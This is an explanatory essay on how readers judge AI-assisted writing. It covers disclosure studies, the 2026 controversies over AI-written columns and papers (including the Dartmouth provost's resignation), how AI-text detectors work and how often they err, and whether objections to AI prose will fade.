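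Readers also care about who was in charge. Fang, Wen and Lee (2026), in *What Influences Readers' and Writers' Perceived Necessity of AI Disclosure?*, gave each of 727 Americans one imaginary case and asked whether the writer needed to disclose the AI help. Some participants answered as the reader and others as the writer. The results are in odds, the chance of a "yes" divided by the chance of a "no".

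Among readers, the odds were about 2.6 times as high when the writer had copied AI's text almost directly as when the writer had used it only for reference. They were 71 per cent lower when the writer had steered the AI towards a definite plan, and 53 per cent lower when the writer could have produced something similar alone. Neither the amount of effort nor the purpose of the text (judging the writer, teaching or entertainment) made a significant difference, though none of the cases was a personal letter.

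Writers were less inclined to disclose than readers were to demand it. Fang and colleagues report that writers' odds were 80 per cent lower, but that figure applies to cases where the AI took the lead. Where the writer had steered it closely, their model puts the gap at

−1.593 + 1.547 = −0.046

on a logarithmic scale, which is practically nothing. Readers and writers therefore disagree most about the cases in which a writer lets the AI decide what to say.

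Röttger and colleagues give readers a good reason to worry about those cases. AI made writers seem 7.8 points more confident and 4.5 points more politically extreme, out of 100. It also made the odds that readers would put them in a higher education bracket 5.3 times as high. The changes were largest when the chatbot had only a number or bullet points to work from. They were about half as large when it rewrote or improved a full paragraph, so even AI-assisted text can give a somewhat false impression of its author. Most of the writers disliked the idea of seeming more extreme, but warning a new group of writers about this did not make them edit more or choose the AI version less often.

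### Do people mind less as they get used to it?

The best test would be to repeat one disclosure experiment every year with the same texts, but nobody appears to have done so. The closest study is a survey about authorship. In *Revisiting computer authorship*, Henrickson and Leppänen (2026) compare answers from 500 people in the winter of 2017–18 with answers from 200 people seven years later. Both groups read the same short article about Finnish local elections, bylined "Valtteri", and then learned that Valtteri was a bot.

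| Who is the author? (after learning that Valtteri is a bot) | 2017–18 | 2024–25 |
|---|---|---|
| Valtteri | 45% | 38% |
| Nobody: it is not possible to say | 30.4% | 36.5% |
| The person who translated the party names | 3.8% | 4.5% |
| Other | 20.8% | 21% |

The differences could easily be due to chance. If anything, people had become slightly less willing to call a bot an author, even though ChatGPT had been released in the meantime. The clearest change was in the next question, which added the research team that built Valtteri as a possible answer. The share who chose the team fell from 17.8 to 7 per cent. Some participants argued that a toolmaker is no more an author than a pen manufacturer is.

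This is weak evidence about the disclosure penalty, because someone can deny that a bot is an author and still enjoy its article. The participants were also unusual. Most came through social media and academic mailing lists, and 54.5 per cent of the second group had a doctorate, compared with about 30 per cent of the first. At most, the survey suggests that seven years of rapid progress in AI did not change how such people think about authorship.

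Studies comparing people who use AI often with people who seldom do have produced conflicting results. Reimann said that frequent users still trusted others less for disclosing AI use, although the penalty was smaller among people with a favourable view of technology. Nakano and colleagues found that readers who rated their own AI skills highly were more tolerant. The contrast was sharpest in Reif, Larrick and Soll's hiring experiment, where managers who did not use AI were less likely to choose a candidate who used it regularly, while managers who used it often tended to prefer such a candidate.

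As in the polls, people may have approved of AI before they used it. Researchers could settle this by giving a random half of a group a chatbot for six months, then testing everyone's reaction to a letter labelled as written with AI help.

### Prejudice or fair inference?

There are two main explanations for the penalty. The first is that readers are prejudiced against AI and mark down good work because the writer used it. The second is that readers are making a reasonable guess. When they learn that AI helped, they infer that the writer put in less effort, knew less or was less sincere than the text alone suggested.

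A simple example shows how a penalty could arise without prejudice. Suppose that half of all job applicants are careful, and that without AI 80 per cent of the careful ones and 20 per cent of the careless ones send a polished letter. The chance that a polished letter comes from a careful applicant is

0.5 × 0.8 ÷ (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 80 per cent.

If AI polishes everyone's letter, the chance is only 50 per cent. Even an employer who likes AI should therefore think less of a polished letter after learning that the applicants used it.

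The prize-winning stories are the best evidence of prejudice. They were equally good under either label, and if readers had been judging effort, they should have marked down a person who used some AI less than AI alone. Nakano's readers may also have been prejudiced. Many complained of mechanical or unnatural language after being told that AI had written part of a text, although AI had written all of it and the highlighted sentences were no more mechanical than the rest.

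The fair-inference explanation better fits how the penalty varies. The penalty is largest for letters to friends, where sincerity matters most, and the political arguments were just as persuasive with an AI label. MediaCat UK, a trade publication, reports a similar pattern in eight studies of advertising. People took an AI label as a sign of low effort and clicked less often, especially on advertisements for handmade products. The effect was weaker when the advertisement emphasised machine efficiency.

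*How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?* (Schilke and Reimann, 2026) gives three reasons for the loss of trust: using AI seems unusual, it suggests that the person is less committed to the job, and it makes the work seem less authentically theirs. The first should weaken as AI use becomes ordinary, but the other two could last longer. However, this explanation relies on correlations between people's answers to several questions, and people may call a colleague uncommitted to justify distrust they already feel.

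Four kinds of experiment could separate the explanations more cleanly.

| Experiment | If the penalty is prejudice | If it is a fair inference |
|---|---|---|
| Credit the help to a hired ghostwriter instead of AI | The ghostwriter costs the author less than AI does | Both cost about the same |
| Say how many hours the writer spent on the text | The AI label costs the same whatever the hours | The penalty shrinks as the hours rise |
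| Add proof that an engineer tested the manual | The penalty remains | Most of it disappears |
| Compare readers' guesses with how the writers really behaved | Readers underrate people who use AI | Readers are right on average |

Sahebi and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which people gave an author less credit the more help the author received, whether from AI or from a person. This supports the view that readers are making a fair inference about how much the author contributed. In a study by Reif, Larrick and Soll, however, observers judged help from AI more harshly than other help, which suggests that some of the penalty is specific to AI. The penalty was much smaller when AI was clearly useful for the task, as a fair inference would predict. Fang and colleagues varied the writer's effort and found no effect on whether people thought disclosure was necessary, but they didn't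 ask how good the text was.

Comparing readers' guesses about writers with how those writers behave would be the most informative, because an inference is fair only if it is usually correct. Researchers could adapt Röttger and colleagues' money game by telling some readers about the AI help and then checking whether the writers who had used it sent back less money.

On present evidence, fair inference and prejudice each partly explain why readers mark down AI-written text. Fair inference accounts for much of the distrust of AI-written apologies and cover letters, which people read mainly to learn about the sender. It explains much less well why a prize-winning story becomes less appealing. Even there, "prejudice" may be too harsh a word, since some readers may want a story to come from a person, as some buyers want an original painting rather than a perfect copy.

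## Why did using AI to write cost people posts and reputations in 2026?

In the second half of 2026, several prominent people were publicly accused of using AI to write. A university provost resigned, a research website removed a statistician's papers, and others had to defend their work in the press. Few were criticised only for using AI. Some had also broken a publisher's rule or been slow to admit what they had done. One man denies using AI at all.

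### The provost of Dartmouth

Santiago Schnell, a mathematical biologist born in Venezuela, became provost, or chief academic officer, of Dartmouth College in July 2025. In a guest column on AI cheating, published in *The Washington Post* on 9 August 2026, he argued that a degree should distinguish what students can do alone from what they can do with AI.

On 26 August, *AI writing has already begun to appear on the opinion pages* (Albergotti, 2026) reported that the news site Semafor had tested 310 guest articles from the previous month's *Post*, *New York Times* and *Wall Street Journal*. Semafor used Pangram, an AI detector that estimates how much of a text generative AI produced. Pangram labelled ten articles as at least 80 per cent AI and another 40 as partly AI. It scored Schnell's column at 100 per cent. Schnell replied that the essay came from his own thinking and that he had then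 used ChatGPT to "refine a few arguments" and check the grammar. He also said that detectors were biased against non-native speakers of English like him.

The student newspaper then tested his other work. The Dartmouth's *Op-eds, academic articles by Provost Santiago Schnell flagged as ‘AI-written’* (2026) reported a median score of 96 per cent for his nine 2026 publications. At least five of them therefore scored 96 or more. Some later accounts implied that AI had produced 96 per cent of everything he wrote, which a median does not show. According to ABC News' *Dartmouth provost resigns following accusations he used artificial intelligence for writing* (2026), the detector classified his writing from before ChatGPT as human. That is a fairly good answer to his point about bias, since he was not a native speaker then either. When Schnell emailed the paper to explain how he used AI, the students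 tested the email, and the detector classified it as AI-written too. He said he had drafted it himself and used AI to help with the language.

On 25 September Dartmouth's president, Sian Beilock, appointed a committee of five, including a former provost, a professor of creative writing and a trustee. The committee published its findings in Dartmouth College's *Review of Concerns Regarding AI Use by Provost Santiago Schnell* (2026), dated 27 October. It read Schnell's emails and the logs of his Dartmouth account with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, and compared them with publishers' rules. It did not use an AI-text detector. Because it had less than a month, it chose pieces for which a rule existed, records survived and a disclosure was missing or incomplete. The findings therefore show that Schnell broke rules in particular cases, but not how often he did so.

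The first breach concerned a paper on chemical kinetics in the journal *ChemSystemsChem*. The logs showed that Schnell had asked Claude to write a mock referee's report, correct the manuscript's files, fix computer code and produce figures. He had also asked it whether any scientific problem should stop him from submitting the paper. The journal required authors to disclose this kind of help, but the paper appeared without a disclosure on 16 September, three weeks after Semafor's article. Schnell told Beilock that he had relied on instructions to authors from before 2025, when he said the publisher began asking for disclosure. The committee found that the publisher had asked for it since at least 2023. On 6 October he wrote to the journal to disclose his use of ChatGPT, but did not mention Claude.

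The second breach was the column in the *Post*, which requires guest writers to confirm that they have not used AI. The committee also concluded that Schnell "was not forthcoming about his AI use". He handed over his college laptop but not the logs of his personal chatbot accounts, and he neither met the committee at the time it requested nor proposed another time.

Beilock announced the provost's resignation the next day in Dartmouth College's *An Update on the Provost Review* (2026), and said the decision was his own. He was also leaving the university. The committee had recommended no disciplinary action, but Palmer (2026) reported in *Dartmouth Provost Resigns Over AI Use* that faculty leaders had planned to hold a no-confidence vote less than two weeks after the announcement.

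### What Schnell was blamed for

A double standard angered many people at Dartmouth, because students there must acknowledge any generative AI they use in coursework. Using AI can't have been the whole offence, since Beilock had called for "more AI" at Dartmouth and the college supplied the Claude account. *Dartmouth Provost’s “AI Dependency” Sparks Backlash* (Palmer, 2026) cites a survey in which 65 per cent of chief academic officers used AI to draft messages to staff or students.

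Of the two rules Schnell broke, the journal's was more sensible. It asked only for disclosure, which takes an author a sentence or two. The *Post* makes contributors confirm that their article was "not created or manipulated with artificial intelligence or editing software". Read literally, that forbids a spell checker, and many honest contributors have probably broken the rule without noticing. But Schnell could not reasonably have thought that it allowed him to refine his arguments with ChatGPT.

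Schnell's alleged lack of candour was the most serious problem for a provost, who oversees academic standards. According to the committee, he gave a journal an incomplete account and withheld records from an inquiry. Schnell referred the Associated Press's questions to his lawyers, who did not immediately reply.

Hendershott (2026) argues in *Dartmouth Sacrifices Its Provost to the AI Panic* that Dartmouth, after promoting AI for years, made a scapegoat of a man who used it as an editor, and that refining one's expression is very different from handing over one's thinking. The distinction is reasonable but does not fit the logs well, since Schnell asked Claude to look for scientific problems and produce figures as well as improve sentences. Some writing teachers would also reject the distinction. John Warner argues in *More Than Words* (2025) that writing is itself a way of thinking, so handing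 over the wording means handing over some of the thought.

Dartmouth would have seemed to overreact if it had forced Schnell out in August because of a score of 100 per cent, but by late October it had chat logs and knew that he had broken two rules and refused to supply other records. A correction to each article and a public apology might still have been enough, and nobody has shown that his resignation made other academics more honest. If he had stayed, though, he would have found it very hard to keep enforcing AI rules on students.

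### The other disputes of 2026

Newspapers disagreed about what guest writers could do, as the rules at four of them show.

| Newspaper | Rule for guest writers | Article that tested it in August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| *The New York Times* | No AI in developing or drafting an essay | Pangram flagged an essay by Jen Easterly, a former head of the US cybersecurity agency; neither she nor the paper commented |
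| *The Washington Post* | Writers confirm that they used no AI or editing software | Schnell's column |
| *Financial Times* | No AI in the writing process | A Harvard professor used AI to shorten his own column, and the paper added a note |
| *The Wall Street Journal* | AI allowed, with no need to disclose it | Stanley Druckenmiller's column |

Druckenmiller, a billionaire investor, had criticised the US Treasury secretary's interventions in the bond market. One line of his piece read, "that isn't a crisis. It is an invoice." When a reporter from the news site NOTUS asked whether a chatbot had written it, Druckenmiller said that he now wrote everything with AI, for the same reason he used a calculator for sums. Paul Gigot, who edits the *Journal*'s opinion pages, defended him, saying that AI was "a fact of modern life" and that what mattered was whether the argument was the author's own and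 the author had the standing to make it. Harrison Dupré (2026) reported in *Top WSJ Editor Approves AI-Assisted Writing* that the *Journal* would not require writers to disclose AI use.

Other editors were stricter. Nieman Lab, which covers the future of journalism, asked 24 American newspapers about AI-written columns, and none of the editors who replied would accept one (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *Newspaper opinion editors push back on AI-written op-eds after WSJ defense*).

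Pangram gave Druckenmiller and Schnell the same score, 100 per cent, for articles published in the same month. Druckenmiller immediately admitted using AI, had broken none of the *Journal*'s rules, and kept his reputation as an investor. The comparison suggests that rules and candour mattered more than AI use, but the two men also differed in other ways. Druckenmiller's job doesn't involve upholding academic standards, and readers wanted his opinion of the Treasury secretary regardless of who wrote the article.

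Kennedy (2026), in *AI commentaries are an abomination*, objects to both ghostwriting and chatbot drafts, and points out that staff or consultants already write many of the columns that politicians and executives sign. If ghostwriting is acceptable, it is hard to say why a chatbot's draft is worse, except that a human ghostwriter can check facts and refuse to write something false.

*What's Really Fueling Higher Ed's AI "Witch Hunt"?* (Palmer, 2026) describes two other academic cases alongside Schnell's. Zvezdelina Stankova, who teaches mathematics at the University of California, Berkeley, had written an opinion piece about her students' weak mathematics. In August the student newspaper ran it through Pangram, which attributed 33 per cent of it to AI. Stankova said she had used AI only to help edit, and the essay had taken several hundred hours of human work, about 80 of them hers. If that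 is right, the essay was AI-assisted rather than AI-written, and her critics had much less to complain about than Schnell's did.

Nicholas Polson, a statistician at the University of Chicago, admitted in September that a language model had helped him write hundreds of papers that year without clear disclosure. SSRN, a website where scholars post papers before peer review, removed his articles. Polson said AI had only helped him pursue original ideas, and suggested his critics were envious. *The Washington Post* put his output at 200 papers in nine months, or about five a week. Even with disclosure, nobody can check five papers a week properly, and other researchers would have to spend time finding any mistakes.

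Ruberry (2026) reports in *Textual sleuths fight AI slop with Pangram* that people credited Pangram, an AI-text detector, with helping to end a lucrative book deal.

The most difficult case is that of the psychotherapist Jonathan Alpert. On 25 November *The New York Times* published his essay against cutting off relatives over politics. Readers posted Pangram results that attributed more than 70 per cent of it to AI. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Did the New York Times Just Accidentally Publish an AI-Generated Article?*, got the same result, and scores above 90 per cent for several of Alpert's other recent articles. Alpert says that he used AI for none of them, that he knew the newspaper's rule and that the essay went through several rounds of revision with its editors. There are no chat logs and no confession, so the public case against him depends mostly on how reliable Pangram is.

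### How AI detectors work

Early detectors measured how predictable a text was. A language model goes through the text and gives each word a probability based on the words before it. The usual summary is perplexity,

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ),

where N is the number of words and pᵢ is the probability of word i. If the model gives every word a one-in-ten chance, the perplexity is 10, and if it gives every word a one-in-fifty chance, the perplexity is 50. Chatbots tend to choose likely words, so their writing has low perplexity. Unfortunately, so does a lot of plain human prose.

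Liang and colleagues (2023) ran 91 English-test essays by non-native speakers through seven AI detectors, which wrongly flagged an average of 61 per cent of them as AI-written. The detectors flagged only about 5 per cent of essays by American 13- and 14-year-olds. When the researchers had ChatGPT enrich the vocabulary of the non-native speakers' essays, the detectors flagged far fewer of them.

Other early detectors were poor too. OpenAI released one in January 2023 that, in the company's own tests, caught only 26 per cent of AI-written text and wrongly flagged 9 per cent of human text. The company withdrew it that July because of its low accuracy. Turnitin, whose plagiarism software many universities already used, added an AI detector in April 2023 and said it wrongly flagged fewer than 1 per cent of human-written papers. Vanderbilt University calculated that a 1 per cent error rate could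 have meant about 750 wrongly flagged papers among the 75,000 it submitted to Turnitin in 2022, and switched the detector off.

Pangram is a neural network trained on human and AI texts to tell them apart, and it does not rely on perplexity. In a 2024 technical report, its founders, Bradley Emi and Max Spero, describe pairing each human text with an AI "mirror" of similar length on the same topic, so that the network learns differences in style rather than subject. They then search a large collection of human writing for texts the network wrongly flags as AI, make mirrors of those and retrain it.

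The company says that Pangram wrongly flags about one human text in 10,000. The main independent check is an audit by Brian Jabarian and Alex Imas of the University of Chicago (2025), who compared four detectors on several kinds of writing. Pangram did best, with error rates close to zero on most texts. But they tested only about 2,000 human passages, too few to confirm a rate as low as one in 10,000. A detector that makes no mistakes on n human texts could still have a true error rate of up to about

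3 ÷ n

If a detector makes no mistakes on 2,000 human texts, its true error rate could still be as high as 0.15 per cent, or 15 in 10,000 (at the usual 95 per cent level of confidence). Confirming the company's figure this way would take about 30,000 human texts without a mistake.

Pangram also reports low error rates on essays by people learning English, although these are the company's own tests. The large bias that Liang and colleagues found may therefore not apply to Pangram. Schnell's older articles are slight evidence that it doesn't, but a detector may do better on old articles if its makers trained it on them. Even a perfect detector would probably flag non-native speakers more often, because they have more reason to ask a chatbot to correct their English. Rules that forbid such help may be a more lasting source of unfairness to them than detector bias.

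Pangram's score estimates how much of a text AI produced, so Stankova's 33 per cent does not mean a one-in-three chance that she used AI. Schnell's 100 per cent does not show that he had no ideas of his own, because the detector analyses only the final wording, and a person can write a complete draft and then have a chatbot reword every sentence.

### How many innocent people would a detector accuse?

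If an editor checks 10,000 human-written texts, a detector with an error rate of one in 10,000 wrongly flags one of them, while a detector with an error rate of one in 100 wrongly flags 100. The chance that a flagged text is AI-written also depends on how many AI-written texts the editor checks. The table assumes that the detector catches 90 per cent of AI-written texts.

| | Error rate of 1 in 10,000 | Error rate of 1 in 100 |
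|---|---|---|
| Human texts wrongly flagged, out of 10,000 | 1 | 100 |
| Share of all flags that are wrong, if there are also 300 AI-written texts | 0.4% | 27% |
| Share of all flags that are wrong, if there are only 30 | 3.6% | 79% |

In the bottom right-hand cell, the detector flags 27 AI-written texts and 100 human ones. About four in five of the writers it flags are therefore innocent, even though it correctly classifies 99 per cent of human texts as human.

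Semafor's results seem reasonably reliable by this standard. If people had written all 310 columns, a detector with Pangram's claimed error rate would be very unlikely to flag any of them, while one with an error rate of one in 100 would flag about three. Pangram labelled ten as AI. At either error rate, most of those ten were probably AI-written, but at the higher rate nobody could tell which ones were mistakes.

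An average error rate is not enough to decide an individual case such as Alpert's. If a writer's natural style resembles a chatbot's, the detector may flag everything he writes, so ten flagged articles are not ten independent pieces of evidence. But readers tested Alpert's essay because it already sounded like AI to them, and a flag is more reliable when there was reason to suspect the text beforehand. The *Times* published an essay by Alpert in 2012, so it would be useful to test his writing from before ChatGPT, as the students at Dartmouth did with Schnell's, though dated drafts would be better evidence.

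Cheap checks also produce more mistakes, because people run more of them. If readers test a million human-written newsletters and articles, even an error rate of one in 10,000 leads to 100 false accusations. Unlike a committee, a reader who posts a screenshot online has no duty to hear the writer's side.

### A witch hunt or ordinary honesty?

Albergotti, whose article began the Dartmouth affair, wrote that he had hoped for smart questions, not a "shame-and-blame witch hunt", and predicted that people would come to regret the outrage. In 2024, Louie Giray had used the term "AI shaming" for looking down on people because they use AI, and argued that such shaming discouraged researchers from being open about using it.

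Palmer found no consensus on where acceptable help ends and dishonesty begins, so academics who use AI risk contempt if they disclose it and exposure if they don't. James Cochran, who directs the writing centre at Hartwick College, told her that AI use casts doubt on a scholar's expertise even if the scholar "just used AI to fix their commas", though doubting someone's expertise for that reason would be prejudice.

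False accusations may also affect some groups more than others. In a 2024 survey by Common Sense Media, an American organisation that studies children and technology, 20 per cent of Black teenagers said a teacher had wrongly flagged their work as AI-written, compared with 7 per cent of white teenagers. These figures are self-reported and do not show whether software or teachers' suspicions were to blame. In either case, teenagers have fewer means to contest an accusation than a provost with lawyers.

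But Schnell, Stankova, Polson and Druckenmiller all admitted using AI in some way, and "witch hunt" suggests that the accused did nothing. The Dartmouth committee asked whether Schnell had followed publishers' rules and told the truth, and did not condemn AI use in general. Universities asked the same questions about plagiarism and invented data long before ChatGPT. Tawnya Means, a consultant on AI in higher education, told Palmer that readers feel "deceived" when a writer hides AI's help, because they want to know what the writer really thinks.

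There is also some evidence of harm to readers. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2026) reports that AI-generated articles were 8.2 times as likely as human-written news to contain invented claims. AI may not have caused all of the difference, because careless writers may be more likely to use it, but the comparison gives editors a practical reason to ask how a contributor produced an article.

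Some of the rules are still hard to defend. Tofel (2026), in *Time for Some Ground Rules for AI and Writing*, asks why a professor should not use AI to condense his own work when Microsoft Word has long suggested edits to people's sentences. An editor could reply that a simple ban is easier to explain than a list of permitted uses, but a ban punishes people for help that doesn't harm readers. A duty to disclose substantial rewording would be fairer.

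Neither description fits every case. Dartmouth's response to Schnell was mostly ordinary enforcement, although the publicity made it harsher. The attacks on Stankova look more like shaming, if her account is right. The people who denounced Alpert relied on a screenshot and did not wait for confirmation, though they may turn out to be correct.

### Did cheap detection revive the dispute?

Without detectors, fewer of these disputes would have happened. Schnell's column had been in print for 17 days before Semafor tested it. Most AI use in newspapers goes undisclosed. The newspaper audit checked 100 articles that Pangram had flagged and found that only five disclosed it. Opinion pieces in the *Post*, the *Times* and the *Journal* were also 6.4 times as likely as the same papers' news articles to contain AI-generated text. Without detectors, readers might have read such columns for years before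 learning how common AI was, and by then they might not have cared.

In July 2026 the newsletter platform Substack added Pangram, an AI-text detector, which made checking easier just before the disputes began. In Columbia Journalism Review's *Pangram dreams of a slop-free future*, Pangram co-founder Spero explains the tool's appeal by asking why he should read a newsletter that its author did not bother to write. People already had that objection, and detection gave them a result they could cite.

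Pachal (2026) argues in *The Druckenmiller op-ed proves AI detection was never the point* that readers judge AI writing on sight, before anyone runs a detector. The August disputes partly support this. A reporter phoned Druckenmiller about his prose, and readers of the *Financial Times* questioned the Harvard professor's column before the newspaper added its note.

Research suggests that some readers are very good at recognising AI-written text. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) asked five people who often used chatbots for writing to judge 300 articles, and the group's majority verdict was wrong about only one. People who seldom used chatbots did little better than chance. So as more people use chatbots, more of them can recognise a chatbot's prose under someone else's name, an effect that those who expect the panic to pass tend to overlook.

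Writers can hide their use of AI, and if they do, being found out makes them look as if they lied, even when the help was harmless. Earlier writing tools did not cause this problem in the same way. Anyone could see that a letter was typed, for example, so recipients had to get used to it or complain.

Better detection might eventually reduce such scandals by making concealment a bad bet. Suppose that disclosing AI use costs a writer D in lost trust, that exposure costs E, and that the chance of exposure is q. Hiding it pays only if

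q × E < D.

If exposure harms a writer ten times as much as disclosure, the writer does better to hide AI use as long as the chance of exposure is below 10 per cent. Detectors raise that chance. Writers who expect a check may start to disclose, which would show readers how ordinary the practice is. Or they may pay for software that disguises AI text, or ask the chatbot for a less recognisable style, and the disputes would continue over writers who were careless and got caught.

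## Will objections to AI-written text fade as earlier ones did?

Some people who followed the disputes of 2026 expect the objections to fade and others think better chatbots will strengthen them, but both groups' reasons are easier to test than their predictions.

### What people predict

In an editorial of 30 October 2026, which Palmer quotes, Semafor's Reed Albergotti predicted that people would look back with regret and wonder why they had minded "a new tool that was so obviously useful". Usefulness explains why people will keep writing with AI, but not why readers would stop objecting. Cycling, for example, has tested riders for banned drugs since the 1960s, even though the drugs are useful to them.

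In *Anti-AI's Cultural Moment Is Over*, Coffin (2026) expects complaints about AI to continue but lose their moral authority. One reason is that some critics are cruel to anyone they suspect of using it. Coffin describes Facebook users attacking someone over a joke picture they wrongly took for AI. The other reason is that AI may weaken corporations' control over how people make and distribute things, which would undercut the claim that opposing AI means opposing big business. But Coffin's examples of cruelty are anecdotes about pictures and music, and American opinion of AI was getting worse when the essay appeared. People who dislike the bullying can also still dislike an AI-written letter.

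Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, compared ChatGPT to the calculator in an interview with the news outlet StrictlyVC in January 2023. He said schools had adapted to calculators by changing what they tested and would adapt to generated text too, though he called it "a more extreme version" of the same change. Altman had a product to sell, but the history of calculators broadly supports his claim about schools. That history has little bearing on people who read novels or letters.

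Gasda (2026), in *How to save writing from AI*, compares AI prose to kudzu, a vine that spread through the American South so quickly that people forget it was ever absent. If the comparison holds, readers may get used to AI prose. Gasda does not welcome this, but he thinks running everyone's work through a detector mostly encourages people to hide their use of AI.

Pachal (2026) argues in *Every new AI launch is making the backlash worse* that scepticism about AI is structural and grows as the tools improve. American polls since 2024 fit this claim, but worry fell the year before, when chatbots also improved a great deal.

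The strongest case that people will continue to value human writing more comes from the American science-fiction writer Ted Chiang, in *Why A.I. Isn't Going to Make Art*, published in *The New Yorker* in 2024. His first argument is that a 10,000-word story contains roughly 10,000 choices, while a short prompt contains very few, so the software fills in the rest with something like an average of what other writers have done. This argument weakens as models improve and people give them longer instructions. His second argument is that the value of some writing depends on who is speaking. A child's fan letter matters to an athlete because the child means it, and a more eloquent letter from a chatbot would matter less. Better software can't weaken this second argument, because it doesn't depend on AI writing badly.

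Chiang was explaining what readers value and did not forecast how many would pay for it. A premium can last in a small market, as it has for mechanical watches. Quartz watches have kept better time since the 1970s, yet mechanical watches still bring in most of the value of Swiss watch exports from a minority of the units. Human writing could similarly keep its prestige while most people usually read AI-written text and rarely think about it.

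### How good is the comparison with earlier alarms?

Objections to AI-written text do resemble earlier ones. Skilled writers are losing status to a machine, as Filippo de Strata's fellow scribes did in Venice. Adults fear for students' minds, as they did when calculators arrived, and several institutions imposed early bans that they soon relaxed. Dan Rockmore, a Dartmouth professor quoted in Dartmouth Alumni Magazine, points out that people also started to think differently when writing and calculators were invented, and says the change calculators brought is "not necessarily bad".

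Unlike a typewriter, generative AI supplies the wording and often some of the thought. A calculator supplies an answer, but anyone can check it. Many writers seem to care more about the wording than the thought. Requarth imagines three reporters. The one least influenced by AI did her own research and then had a chatbot tidy her prose. A detector would flag only her article, and he thinks other writers would judge her the most harshly. If he is right, some of the present disapproval is aimed at the wrong people and could fade as writers think harder about what they object to. But they might instead start to condemn the other two reporters.

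Readers can also be mistaken about who wrote a text, a problem that typewriters did not cause. People can get used to a practice only if they know it is happening.

Effort used to be evidence of care, but AI has made that evidence unreliable. In *The Effort Heuristic* (2004), Kruger and colleagues found that students who were told a poet had spent 18 hours on a poem rated it more highly than students who were told it had taken four. Earlier inventions such as the typewriter also saved effort, but people still had to think of something to say.

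AI-written text is also almost free to produce. A Venetian printer had to buy paper and sell hundreds of copies to recover the cost, which limited how much rubbish he could afford to print. Someone with a chatbot can produce a book for less than the price of a coffee and lose almost nothing if nobody reads it.

Finally, the software keeps changing before people fully get used to any one version. Complaints about clumsy prose go out of date, as Halio's complaint about the Macintosh did, but each new model renews other objections because it can do more of a writer's job.

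None of these differences matters much when readers want only information. Chua (2026) points out in *Which Hunt?* that Reuters, the Associated Press and Bloomberg were adding machine-generated text to financial stories before the current generation of AI. The Associated Press began automating its company earnings reports in 2014, and few readers minded because they just wanted the profit figure. Chua thinks authorship matters when readers value the form of the words or want to hear from a particular person. That distinction predicts the disputes of 2026 better than the comparison with calculators does, but it does not explain why opinion columns, which are often ghostwritten and valued for their ideas, caused the most controversy.

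### Six objections

People who object to AI-written text can mean at least six things, and each objection could fade for a different reason. The ranges below count from 2026 and are rough guesses, most based on one or two historical comparisons.

| Objection | What could make it fade | What could keep it alive | Rough time to fade | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor quality | Better models | Sameness, invented facts | 2–5 years for routine prose, longer for literature | Improvement since 2022 |
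| Cheating | New ways of testing students | Take-home and online courses | 5–15 years, though some bans will stay | About 20 years for calculators |
| Deception | Disclosure, or readers who assume AI helped | Concealment and exposure | 10–20 years for routine writing; perhaps never for personal work | Ghostwriting, chess |
| Lost income | Pay deals, or writers leaving the trade | Further job losses | 2–10 years for organised writers, 20–30 for others | Musicians' strike, length of a career |
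| Flooding | Filters and limits | Text that costs almost nothing | 5–10 years for readers, much longer for editors | Email spam |
| Loss of personal contact | Habit | Effort as part of the message | Several decades, perhaps never | Handwritten condolences |

The objection that AI-written text is poor quality is the most likely to fade, as warnings about text-message spelling did, because the feared harm is already shrinking. Readers who don't know that AI was involved often prefer its prose. But people could start objecting that AI-written texts are too alike. Doshi and Hauser (2024) had about 300 people write very short stories, some with ideas from a chatbot. Readers rated the stories written with those ideas more highly on average, but those stories were also more like one another. A better model would not necessarily fix this, since everyone might follow the same advice from it.

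Objections about cheating should fade mainly because schools change their rules. Picardo reports that some school departments have moved assessment into the classroom, while others are buying detectors or redesigning homework. Chua describes a college in Dublin that sets a permitted level of AI use for each assignment, and Perkins, Furze and colleagues published a five-level scale of this kind in 2024. Clear levels would help students such as the Dartmouth undergraduate who found sources through Claude and only later learned that her class did not allow AI. She asked *Dartmouth Alumni Magazine* whether she would have to report herself.

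Calculators took about 20 years to become an established part of examinations for older pupils. The same period from ChatGPT's release would end in 2042, but schools reacted much faster to AI, so five to 15 years from now seems a reasonable estimate for AI to become established in them too. Some tests will continue to forbid AI after that, as some still forbid calculators.

It is harder to predict what will happen to the objection that AI-written text deceives readers, because it could end in opposite ways. Writers might disclose AI help so often that nobody feels tricked, or readers might come to assume that everyone uses it. Publishing may be moving towards the second outcome. Friedman (2026) reports in *Writers' AI Fears Often Run Ahead of the Facts* that every major publisher uses AI in its ordinary business, and expects that literary agents and editors who avoid it altogether will become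 hard to find.

Ghostwriting suggests that people will accept help with some kinds of writing and resent it in others. American presidents have employed speechwriters since the 1920s, and few voters feel deceived. But when the columnist Drew Pearson said on television in 1957 that John F. Kennedy had not written his prize-winning book *Profiles in Courage*, Kennedy threatened to sue and the network retracted the claim. It still made news in 2008 when his aide Ted Sorensen acknowledged that he had drafted most of the chapters.

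Chess offers a longer test of whether objections to computer help fade. A machine beat the world champion in 1997, and players now study with software far stronger than any human. Yet nearly 30 years later, they still face expulsion if they use it during a game. Literary prizes are contests too, and Chua recounts how a major one dropped a novel by Thélyson Orélien after critics with AI detectors disputed that he had written it unaided. Orélien denies using AI, which Chua notes is almost impossible for him to prove. In a case like his, people can still object strongly to deception even when there is little evidence of it.

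Rules about honesty also predate AI writing tools. The Dartmouth College committee found that Schnell had fallen short of the college's Academic Honor Principle, which would still apply even if every publisher allowed AI.

Lost income is a different objection because it does not depend on what readers think of the text. Hui, Reshef and Zhou (2024) found that after ChatGPT's release, freelancers on a large online marketplace earned about 5 per cent less a month in the occupations most exposed to it, such as writing and editing. The effect was fairly small, but it was measured early, and later models are much better.

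Writers with a union or a legal claim can bargain. The Writers Guild of America ended its 2023 strike with a contract that stops studios from crediting AI as a writer or making writers use it. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over books it had taken from pirate libraries. These deals resemble the one that ended the American musicians' recording ban after about two years, so complaints from organised writers could ease within a decade. Freelance copywriters have nobody to bargain with and may keep objecting for the rest of their careers.

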